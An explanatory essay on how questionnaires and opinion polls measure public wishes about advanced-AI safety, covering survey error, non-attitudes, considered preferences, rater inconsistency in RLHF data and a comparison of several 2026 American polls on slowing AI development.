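# Stakeholder questionnaires about the safety of advanced AI: what they ask, what they find and how they mislead

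## How a questionnaire turns public wishes into requirements for AI

Governments, AI companies, polling firms and academic researchers use questionnaires to find out what people want from advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the ones companies expect to build next. They typically ask whether outside experts should test a powerful model, or how much respondents worry about a particular danger. Ministers and campaigners cite the answers to support safety rules, and some companies draw on them when deciding how a model should behave.

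In software engineering, a *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, builds or governs a system, or whom it affects. *Elicitation* means finding out what these people want the system to do or avoid. The aim is to produce a *requirement*, a statement of what the system must do or be that is specific enough to check. Many requirements for advanced AI concern a *safety property*, a feature that prevents or limits harm, such as accepting shutdown by the system's operators.

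Zowghi and Coulin (2005), in *Requirements Elicitation*, tell developers to consult everybody whom a system affects. For advanced AI that means most people in the world, whereas a payroll program might affect only three departments and the tax office. A questionnaire can go to the general public and to chatbot users, who know where the chatbot fails them. It can also go to non-users, who include people who avoid AI and people whose job applications an AI system screens without their knowledge. Workers see what automation does to a task, developers know which promises they can test, experts follow the research on risk, and officials will have to enforce the resulting rules. Small children cannot fill in a form and future people do not exist yet, so somebody else has to speak for them. Faisandier, Roedler and Adcock, in the systems engineering reference article *Stakeholder Needs Definition*,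 warn that engineers also tend to forget people who do not want the system to exist at all. Some people do oppose advanced AI in this way, and a questionnaire about how to make a model safer has no answer option for them unless its designer thought to include one.

American academics ran national surveys devoted to AI in 2018 and 2019. In October 2023, the British government commissioned a survey in nine countries ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Starting that year, AI companies, including OpenAI, ran their own exercises to gather views on how models should behave. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, with very little coverage of the Global South.

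The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, is a good example of such a questionnaire. The polling firm Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 adults online in five days, a little over a thousand each in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for a government-backed safety institute to evaluate such systems ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. In nearly every country, more than half worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, about AI helping to design biological weapons, and about humans losing control of AI. Fewer agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, but no more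 than 13% disagreed in any country. Asked whether AI brings more risks or more benefits, more respondents chose benefits in Italy, Singapore and South Korea, and more chose risks in the other six countries.

### From a wish to a percentage

A pollster might want to know what percentage of British adults want AI to stay under human control. Survey researchers use the term *total survey error* for everything that can make the published percentage differ from the true one. *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010) calls this framework the central organising structure of the field, and concedes that most surveys never estimate its parts. *Survey Quality* (Hansen, Benson and colleagues, 2016) lists seven types of error, of which four concern who answers (coverage, sampling, nonresponse and adjustment) and three concern what the answers mean (validity, measurement and processing).

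The *population* is the whole group whose views the pollster wants to know, here every adult in Britain. This choice excludes children, and people abroad who will be affected by a model built in London. No complete list of British adults with working contact details exists, so the pollster uses a substitute, such as a file of postal addresses or an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. *Coverage error* comes from differences between the population and this substitute list. An opt-in panel, for example, leaves out people who don't use the internet, and they may well have different views about leaving decisions to machines.

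The pollster picks a *sample* from the list at random, so the result will differ a little from what the full list would have given. This difference is called *sampling error*. Some of the chosen people never reply, and if their answers would have differed from those of the people who do, the result is *nonresponse error*. For instance, an invitation that mentions AI may appeal most to people who are already excited or frightened by it.

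Poor coverage and nonresponse can badly bias even an enormous survey. Bit by Bit's *Representation*, part of a textbook on social research, describes how the Literary Digest, an American magazine, posted ballots to 10 million people before the presidential election of 1936. It took their names mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The roughly 2.4 million ballots returned pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won in a landslide. People with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and more likely to favour Landon, and among those who received a ballot, Landon's supporters were more likely to return it. The magazine wrote to everybody on its list, so sampling error played no part.

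The pollster also has to turn the wish into a question. A *closed question* offers a fixed list of answers ("How much do you agree or disagree that AI should stay under human control?"), while an *open question* lets respondents answer in their own words. A question has a *validity* problem when it measures something other than what the pollster wants to measure. The British survey's published finding closest to our wish is about worry that humans will lose control. But someone can insist on human control without worrying, because they are confident that humans will keep it, and someone else can worry a good deal and still think the benefits are worth the risk. Quoting the share of people who worry as the share who demand human control therefore misreports the finding.

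*Measurement error* is the difference between what respondents think and what they answer. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which researchers call *acquiescence*. Others take "control" to mean an off switch when the pollster meant laws.

Next, somebody codes the answers by sorting them into categories that can be counted, which can introduce *processing error*. An open answer such as "there should always be someone who can pull the plug" might go under "shutdown" or "regulation", depending on the coder. Closed questions avoid this difficulty, but respondents must then fit their views into a fixed list of answers. *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (Goguen and Linde, 1993) reproduces an interview in which a respondent had to choose between Republican, Democrat, Independent "or what". The respondent said "As a person", then "Christian", and finally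 explained that, for a Jehovah's Witness, the only government that counted was God's kingdom. This answer was probably recorded as "Other" or "Don't know".

### Margin of error, weighting and bias

Newspapers print a margin of error beside many polls. It covers sampling error alone. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* agree, the usual formula is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 people and *p* at one half, where the margin is widest, this comes to 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster repeated such a survey many times, the true figure would fall inside the margin about 95 times in 100. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the association of American opinion researchers, cautions that doubling the sample to 2,000 narrows the margin by only about a point, and that a subgroup of 200 people has its own margin of 6.9 points.

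A larger sample reduces sampling error because that error is random, but it doesn't reduce bias. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* explains the difference with a thought experiment in which the same survey is run 1,000 times. The scatter of the results around their average is random error, and the distance from that average to the truth is bias.

An invented case shows how the two combine. Suppose 40% of a country's adults have a degree, but 60% of the 1,000 people who answer a survey do. Of those who answer, half of the graduates and 70% of the non-graduates want a law that keeps AI under human control, so the raw result is 58%. The pollster then applies *weighting*, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Each graduate now counts as two thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half, and the result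 rises to 62%. But suppose non-graduates who take surveys like technology more than those who don't, and 80% of all non-graduates want the law. The true national figure is then 68%, so the weighted survey is six points too low. Its random error, as a standard deviation, is about 1.6 points. Hansen and colleagues' measure of total error adds the square of the bias to the square of the random error, and its square root is √(6² + 1.6²), or 6.2 points. With 10,000 respondents in the same proportions, the total error would still be 6.0 points.

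So the weights corrected the share of graduates in the sample but not the kind of non-graduate who answers. Error that arises in weighting is called *adjustment error*. Weighting on more traits helps, and Pew Research Center usually uses twelve in its own polls, according to its *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). The same guide cites studies in which a poll's average total error was closer to twice what the reported margin of error implies. Researchers can check an election poll against the vote that follows, but no vote will show how many people wanted AI under human control, so the corresponding error in an AI survey is much harder to find.

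If the British survey's 1,090 UK respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be 3 points. But according to AAPOR, a margin of error has no meaning for opt-in surveys. Their pollsters sometimes publish a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but depends on assumptions that are hard to verify. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports that Deltapoll surveyed people online and weighted the results to each country's adult population, but does not explain how the firm recruited them. The gap between 65% support for a safety institute in Italy and 62% in the UK is too small to rely on. The 17-point gap between Japan and the UK on independent testing is too large to be chance, but translation and differences in how people in each country tend to answer surveys could account for some of it.

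### From a percentage to a requirement

Suppose all this goes well and the pollster reports that 80% of British adults want AI to stay under human control. The total survey error framework covers errors only up to that figure. An engineer can't design a system to meet this wish, and an inspector can't check whether a system meets it, because it doesn't specify which human should have control, over what, what people would give up for it, or how anyone would test for it. Each row of the following table, which gives illustrative examples, is compatible with the same "agree" answer.

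| Who has control | Over what | At what cost | Tested how |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's operators | Whether a running system continues | Work lost at each stop | Order a shutdown in the middle of a task and see whether every copy stops |
| A hospital doctor | Each treatment that the system proposes | Slower care, more staff time | Search the records for treatments that began without approval |
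| The individual user | Purchases and messages that an AI agent makes on the user's behalf | Frequent requests for permission | Set the agent a task that it could finish faster by not asking |
| A national regulator | Whether a model stays on the market | Loss of a service that people depend on | Rehearse a withdrawal order and time the response |

The rows can also conflict. Operators who can stop every copy at once can stop the one that the doctor is using.

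Faisandier and colleagues describe how engineers turn people's needs into requirements in an orderly project. The process starts with a real need, which people seldom express clearly. The need they are aware of is the perceived need, and the part of it they state, with priorities attached, is the expressed need. Engineers keep the needs that look feasible and translate them into specifications. In the article's example, the real need is to identify infectious diseases easily. People perceive this as a need to carry out medical tests in particular places, and if safety matters most to them, they may put protecting the person who runs the test ahead of making the test easier to run.

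A poll on AI records people's perceived needs, usually in the pollster's words. Their considered preferences, meaning what they would want after learning the facts and weighing the drawbacks, may be different. Someone still has to choose which wishes to keep and turn them into requirements, and in public debate this tends to be a ministry, a company or a campaign group that favours a particular result. Good questions leave less room for interpretation. The British question on a safety institute specified that a government-backed body would evaluate powerful AI, but not how powerful a system has to be, what counts as passing, or what happens to a model that fails.

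### What questionnaires fail to draw out

Requirements engineers regard questionnaires as quick but shallow. Zowghi and Coulin write that a questionnaire reaches many stakeholders at little expense, but that nobody can follow up an interesting answer and respondents cannot ask what a term means. They therefore consider it most useful as an early checklist that prepares for other methods, and want its concepts to be well established and clear to both sides before anyone sends it out. The concept of "human control of AI" is hardly that well established or clear.

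Goguen and Linde see a deeper obstacle, which is that people can do many things they cannot describe. Most explain badly how they tie their shoelaces, because they learned by watching and have never needed to put it into words. Much skilled work is similar. A nurse may know when to distrust an automated alarm but be unable to list the signs, so a survey on what nurses need from AI oversight would miss what matters most. Goguen and Linde would rather watch people at work and analyse how they talk to one another.

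Interviews allow follow-up questions, and they have done well in experiments. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) pooled the available studies and found interviews, preferably structured ones, among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. Surprisingly, the analyst's experience seemed to make no difference. Davis and colleagues treat all these findings as preliminary because hardly any of the studies had been replicated. *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos) added 13 studies, and interviews still came out ahead, although only three of the nine new papers were similar enough to other work to contribute to the results.

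None of this directly compares interviews with questionnaires. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) narrowed 564 publications to 30 studies of 43 techniques. Its combined findings cover interviews, sorting, protocol analysis (in which people think aloud as they work) and laddering (in which the analyst builds a hierarchy of concepts from what the user says), but not questionnaires. Practitioners widely believe that questionnaires produce less in-depth information, which is plausible, but that belief does not come from these experiments.

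Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo point out in *Study of Elicitation Techniques Adequacy* that interviews are not always the right choice either. Their guide matches techniques to circumstances, such as how far away the informants live, how much time they have and how clearly the problem is defined. It also sorts techniques by the number of people in a session, and the largest category, "mass", begins at six. Results from projects of that size apply only loosely to a survey of ten thousand people in nine countries.

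## Perceived needs, made-up answers and considered preferences

Planners of public services had to decide what counts as a need long before AI companies did. Economists can measure demand by what people will pay, but social services usually don't charge. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, observed that British administrators and researchers instead used four definitions of need. These definitions also apply well to AI safety. One example is a stop control for an AI agent that pays a company's invoices by itself, which lets staff halt the agent partway through.

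*Normative need* is a shortfall from a standard set by experts. If security engineers hold that any agent with access to money must have a stop control, every office that runs such an agent without one is in need, whatever its staff think. *Felt need*, or perceived need, is what people say they want when asked. *Expressed need* is felt need turned into action, as when customers refuse to buy the agent until the vendor adds a stop control. (Faisandier and colleagues use "expressed need" for a need that someone merely states.) *Comparative need* is found by comparing those who lack a service with similar people or organisations that have it. If a bank has a stop control, and a clinic runs the same agent with the same access to its accounts but has none, the clinic is in need.

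Something that is a need under one of these definitions is often not a need under another. Bradshaw's example is fluoride in the water supply, which public health specialists accepted as a need long before the public felt or demanded it. The stop control may be similar, since an office worker who has never seen an agent go wrong has little reason to want the control.

Bradshaw considered felt need inadequate by itself. People can't ask for a service they have never heard of, some hate to admit that they need help, and others ask for help they could do without. He didn't think experts should decide alone either, because they contradict one another and revise their standards, and because saying that someone is in need always involves a value judgement about which conditions a society should tolerate. He left it to policymakers to decide which needs are real. Clayton (1983), in *Social Need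 Revisited*, applied the taxonomy to a housing authority's assessment of elderly people's need for sheltered housing, and discussed problems both with Bradshaw's approach and with using a word like "need" to make policy.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Some survey answers don't reflect even a felt need. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse used a study that asked the same voters the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept the same position.

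The only plausible explanation Converse could find for the changes in voters' answers was that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. If opinions had drifted over time, a person's answer from two years earlier should have predicted their current answer better than one from four years earlier, and it didn't. He tested this explanation on a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, and it fit the answers almost perfectly. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The explanation fit the other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds. Researchers now use the term *non-attitude* for an answer that someone with no prior view makes up on the spot.

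A poll can show majority support even when most of the supporters have no opinion. If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and everybody else tosses a coin, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For this to equal 13 in 20, *s* must be 30%. If 30% of people firmly want a stop control, nobody firmly opposes it and the other 70% answer at random, a poll will show 65% support, and more than half of those supporters will have no opinion.

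Converse tested whether bad wording explained the unsteady answers by looking at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much steadier, so the wording worked for people who cared about the subject. Answers were also steadier on jobs and race than on foreign aid. Most people's answers today about losing a job to AI are probably at the steady end of this range, and their answers about the powers of a safety institute at the unsteady end.

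### Answers from people with several opinions

Other political scientists, such as Christopher Achen, replied that most people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, disagreed with both sides. They argued that people have a mixture of *considerations*, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily. One teacher in their study gave opposite answers a month apart and seems to have meant both. In May the teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because the schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

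Their data came from interviews with 457 Americans in 1987, 360 of whom took part again a month later. Interviewers asked some people afterwards what had gone through their minds as they answered, and between 36% and 48% of this group showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. They told others to think aloud before answering, and about 75% of those people showed some ambivalence. In the first group, people whose remarks all pointed the same way gave the same answer in both months around 90% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50% to 59% of the time, although there were at most 11 of them on any issue.

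Suppose four fifths of a woman's considerations favour the stop control and she answers with the first one she thinks of. She will give the same answer in two interviews 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is close to Converse's 13 in 20. So a pollster can't tell from the repeat rate alone whether the public is mostly answering at random or nearly everybody leans one way but wavers. In the second case, people have leanings that a pollster could discover.

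The same person can hold both positive and negative attitudes towards AI, according to work by Schepman and Rodway cited in *Conditional Values* (2026). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers from PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the typical respondent finished the whole survey, about 20 questions, in 13 minutes. The paper therefore treats the answers as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news may well have influenced.

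Asking people to think harder does not seem to solve the problem. Zaller and Feldman expected it to, but the people who thought aloud first were no steadier in their answers a month later than those who had just answered, and the less politically aware among them were less steady. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the people who just answered could say that they had no interest in the issue, which removed many people without opinions from that group. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons made people's reported attitudes less reliable, especially if they knew little about the subject. Wilson's explanation is that people mention the reasons they can put into words and neglect their feelings.

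Some public opinion is firmer than this. In an anniversary reflection on his book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller wrote that it had largely ignored opinions that owe little to ideology or political leaders, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Some fears about AI could be just as hard to change.

### Preferences that depend on the method of asking

Psychologists found that people can also contradict themselves within a single session. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) recounts an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran at a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets. One gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. They then named the lowest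 price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

Slovic explains this by suggesting that people think about different things in the two tasks. When they choose, they look mainly at the chance of winning. When they set a price, they start from the prize and don't adjust downwards enough. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiment and tried to eliminate the effect, but couldn't. Others eventually did so in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Nobody gets this kind of practice in choosing safety rules for advanced AI. Someone might well choose the cheaper of two models but put a higher price on the safer one when asked to value each.

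Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while they are answering, so they may not have had one beforehand. Such preferences may not last. Simon et al. (2008) studied how people's preferences shift as they work towards a decision, and found that the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The opinion someone gives at the end of a survey may therefore result from taking it.

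AI companies face this problem directly, because they train models on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one participant in PRISM had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, though they concede that telling the two apart is a matter of judgement. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful various requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. This was an extreme case, and 71% of the paired scores for requests that the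 researchers considered equivalent were within 15 points of each other.

The inconsistent raters also tended to rate requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The choice of how much inconsistency to tolerate therefore partly determines what the model will treat as harmful.

### What makes a preference considered

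A *considered preference* is what a person wants once they know the relevant facts, have heard the arguments against their first view, have had time to think, and understand what they and others would have to give up. An accountant with a considered preference for the stop control knows that halting the agent can leave half the suppliers unpaid. She has heard a colleague argue that a disgruntled employee could misuse it, has thought it over for a few days, and accepts that someone will have to spend time watching the agent. Nobody meets these conditions perfectly, so a preference can only be more or less considered.

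An answer on a form doesn't show whether the person met them. Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference, including stability over time, consistency across equivalent wordings and agreement with what the person chooses. The table below gives four tests for the stop control.

| Test | How to run it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stability on re-asking | Ask again a month later | People who answer at random repeat themselves half the time |
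| Survival of counter-arguments | Explain the risk of misuse, then ask again | Some people dig in out of stubbornness, and others give way out of politeness |
| Consistency across equivalent wordings | Ask whether staff should be able to stop the agent, and later whether it should have to stop when staff tell it to | Someone may misunderstand "stop" in the same way both times |
| Willingness to bear the cost | Offer a slower agent with the control or a faster one without | People with less time or money may want it just as much but be unable to afford it |

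Repeating a question identifies people without opinions less reliably than one might expect. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the rest choose at random between two answers, a quarter of those choosing at random will give the same answer three times in a row. More than a third of the people who give the same answer every time will then have no opinion.

Someone can also pass every test and be wrong about the facts. A manager who wrongly believes that the stop control deletes the company's records may oppose it month after month, however the question is worded, and pay extra to avoid it. Researchers therefore also need to check what respondents know. However, a person who sees good reasons on both sides may fail the stability test despite having thought about the matter for years.

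### Should developers follow considered preferences?

Philosophers and economists distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which show in what people choose, and *ideal preferences*, which people would have if they were rational and informed. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that developers mostly work from the revealed kind. The case for following considered preferences, which are a practical approximation of ideal ones, goes roughly like this:

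1. AI systems should satisfy the preferences of the people they affect.
2. When a person's first answer differs from their considered preference, the considered preference is the better guide to what they want.
3. Developers can find out, at least roughly, what people's considered preferences are.
4. Developers may act on those preferences even when they conflict with what people say.
5. So developers should follow considered preferences.

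The argument is most convincing when someone has a fact wrong. If an office manager is happy to leave the agent unsupervised because she wrongly thinks it can't move money, doing as she says won't get her what she wants.

**Some wants need no reflection.** A widow who doesn't want a chatbot to imitate her late husband doesn't need a briefing first, and it would be insulting to treat her wish as provisional until she had read one. Wilson's experiments also suggest that deliberation can distort a preference that is mostly about feeling. This seems right, and it limits the second premise. Reflection improves a wish to the extent that the wish depends on a prediction, for example that a stop control will prevent fraud. Many wishes about AI safety, unlike the widow's, depend on a prediction because people want a rule for what they expect it to prevent.

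No briefing is neutral, because somebody has to choose the facts and decide which objections to answer. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research. The polling firm YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the idea, and found 51% in favour. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the gap, although one of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition and still found 60% in favour. It also worried that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might produce "pseudo-opinions". If a sentence or two can change answers this much, a day of presentations could change them much more.

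However, answers given without a briefing aren't neutral either, since they depend on the question's wording and on what respondents have recently seen in the news. Researchers can at least publish a briefing so that others can criticise it. They can also let opponents write rival briefings and give them to different groups. If most people in every group still want the stop control, the choice of briefing hardly matters. If the groups' answers diverge, researchers should report the range.

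**Nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions.** Researchers can give people a weekend of briefings, but they can't give them all the relevant facts, particularly about systems that don't exist yet. Worse, Slovic's work raises the possibility that two equally good ways of informing the same person would lead her to different conclusions, in which case she has no single considered preference to find. The third premise therefore holds only in a modest form. A researcher can report what particular people wanted after a particular briefing, and others can repeat the exercise. A company that only reasons about what its users "would really want" has no such evidence, and can too easily conclude that they would want whatever it already planned to sell.

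**Overriding what people say is paternalistic.** Bradshaw noted that experts face this charge when they judge working-class needs by middle-class standards. Suppose a freelancer tells her agent to stop asking for confirmation before each payment, but the developer keeps the confirmations because a well-informed user would want them. It is her money, and she might reasonably prefer to risk losing some of it. The developer could instead explain the risk, ask again and then do as she says, which respects both her considered preference and her right to decide.

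That doesn't work for a safety property that protects other people. A freelancer can't waive a shutdown mechanism on behalf of everyone a runaway system might harm, any more than one household can decide about fluoride for a whole town. But the reason for overriding her is then to protect others, and developers shouldn't present it as what she would want on reflection. The fourth premise is therefore unnecessary when other people are at risk, and it is weak when the user is the only one at risk.

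**Preferences may be the wrong target.** Li draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 distinguished several things an AI system might follow, including instructions, preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict. An employee might instruct the agent to pay an invoice tonight and prefer not to hear about it again, although it is in her interest that somebody checks the invoice for fraud. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption that a system follows people's values if it satisfies their preferences. As Li describes their alternative, AI systems would be more like tools built for a purpose, and would follow norms suited to their setting. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis. A system trained on the average of their preferences could serve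 both badly, but both professions accept principles such as patient autonomy and doing no harm.

Li also mentions preferences that people have adapted to constrained circumstances, a problem associated with the economist Amartya Sen. Better information won't remove this problem. A warehouse worker who has never been able to refuse monitoring may say he doesn't mind an AI system watching him, and keep saying so after an excellent briefing, because he doesn't believe refusing is a real option.

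A defender of considered preferences can reply that nurses, physicians and patients would still have to agree on what the hospital's system should do, and that asking them is one way to find out which rules they could accept. The question would then be which rule they think should bind everyone, not what each of them would like for themselves. Li warns, though, that this kind of participation depends on institutions that can organise it, and could leave groups without such institutions worse off.

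## National polls with fixed answers

Most national polls on AI safety use closed questions, which measure three different things, though newspapers tend to report the results as what the public "wants". For example, pollsters asking about AI agents that pay a company's invoices measure *worry* when they ask how afraid people are that the agents will empty a bank account. They measure *support for a policy* when they ask whether the government should license the companies selling the agents. They measure a *wish about how the system behaves* when they ask whether an agent should halt in the middle of a payment run if a clerk tells it to. Only the answer to this last question describes something an engineer could build.

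The United States in the autumn of 2026 is a good test case because several pollsters asked about the same subject within a few weeks. In the second week of September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down together, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

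### Five American polls in four weeks

Within days, the London firm Public First was polling Americans for the news outlet Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of the poll's wording, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds the share who didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* presents the broadcaster's own poll with YouGov. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of the fourth poll, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its dates and sample size. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers the last poll, by the Associated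 Press and the research centre NORC.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, as reported | Result | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults, ±2.2 points | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue because of significant benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% | Policy |
| Politico/Public First | Same | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | Worry |
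| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | Views on slowing or stopping AI development | Most want to slow it, very few want a complete stop | Policy |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults, ±3 | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer | Policy |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world? | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% | Policy |
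| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% | Worry |
| Quinnipiac University | Same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% | Policy |
| Quinnipiac University | Same | Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% | Policy |
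| AP-NORC | Published by 8 October, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% | Worry |
| AP-NORC | Same | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 8 in 10 | Policy |

On every question about pace, more people favoured caution than speed. Five pollsters found this using different wordings, so it is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. It also held among both parties' voters, though only narrowly among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, of whom 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Among Kamala Harris's voters, the figures were 58% and 28%. In each group, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain.

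The size of the majority is much less clear. A campaign group could truthfully report that 77% of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and a lobbyist could truthfully reply that only 30% want them to stop.

### Wording, answer options and the news

Public First's question for Politico had no answer for people who wanted companies to carry on more slowly. Quinnipiac's did, and 47% chose it, more than chose any of the other three answers. The two results could easily come from the same public. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% would also have chosen a pause in the Politico poll, the other 18 points of that poll's 48% could have come from people who wanted to slow down. That would be about two in five of them, and the rest could have chosen "continue" or "don't know".

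Public First also tied a policy to a claim about the technology. A cancer patient who is frightened of AI but thinks it isn't nearly good enough yet might hesitate over a sentence that joins "good enough" to a pause. A different condition can make agreement easier. Common Dreams reports that the progressive pollster Data for Progress found more than two thirds of voters in favour of a pause until guardrails exist. Few people would want to lift a pause before then, so a sponsor who favours a pause has reason to word the question that way.

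Pollsters also differ in how they treat undecided people. In Politico's poll, 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters didn't know whether they wanted a pause, compared with 22% of the whole sample. The share must have been much higher among everyone else, most of whom presumably didn't vote. If they made up a third of the sample, about 37% of them didn't know. These are the people most likely to give answers that don't reflect a real opinion when a pollster doesn't let them say they don't know.

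The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for the undecided. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question from February, to which 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". Compared with AP-NORC's 64%, Pew's 63% suggests that opinion hardly changed between February and October. But if Pew's undecided are excluded, 75% said "too quickly", and AP-NORC's figure looks like a fall of 11 points. Americans probably didn't become less worried about AI over that period, so it is more likely that people who would have said "not sure" chose "about right" instead.

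Estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will wipe out humanity run from 17% to 73%, depending on which answers count as fear. In Politico's poll, 17% thought it almost certain. Adding those who called the risk significant gives 37%, and adding those who called it "moderate" gives 63%, which the press rounded up to two thirds. Landymore's headline about a terrified majority depends on including the "moderate" group. Quinnipiac's 73% includes anyone at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, an answer someone could reasonably give even if they put the chance at one in a hundred.

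CBS News found that most Americans want the US to develop AI faster than China, but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of staying in front. These findings are compatible, since people can want both and still consider one more important. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a similar choice from December 2025, when 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

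News coverage probably affected some answers in the autumn polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever comes to mind, a well-publicised essay by the head of an AI company should make "slow down" a more common answer for a while.

However, answers to questions that pollsters had asked before barely changed. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both polls had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026).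 AP-NORC's 64% for "too fast" is also within the range of earlier polls, from 59% in a January Fox News poll (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*) to 71% in a May YouGov poll for the Economist (TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*).

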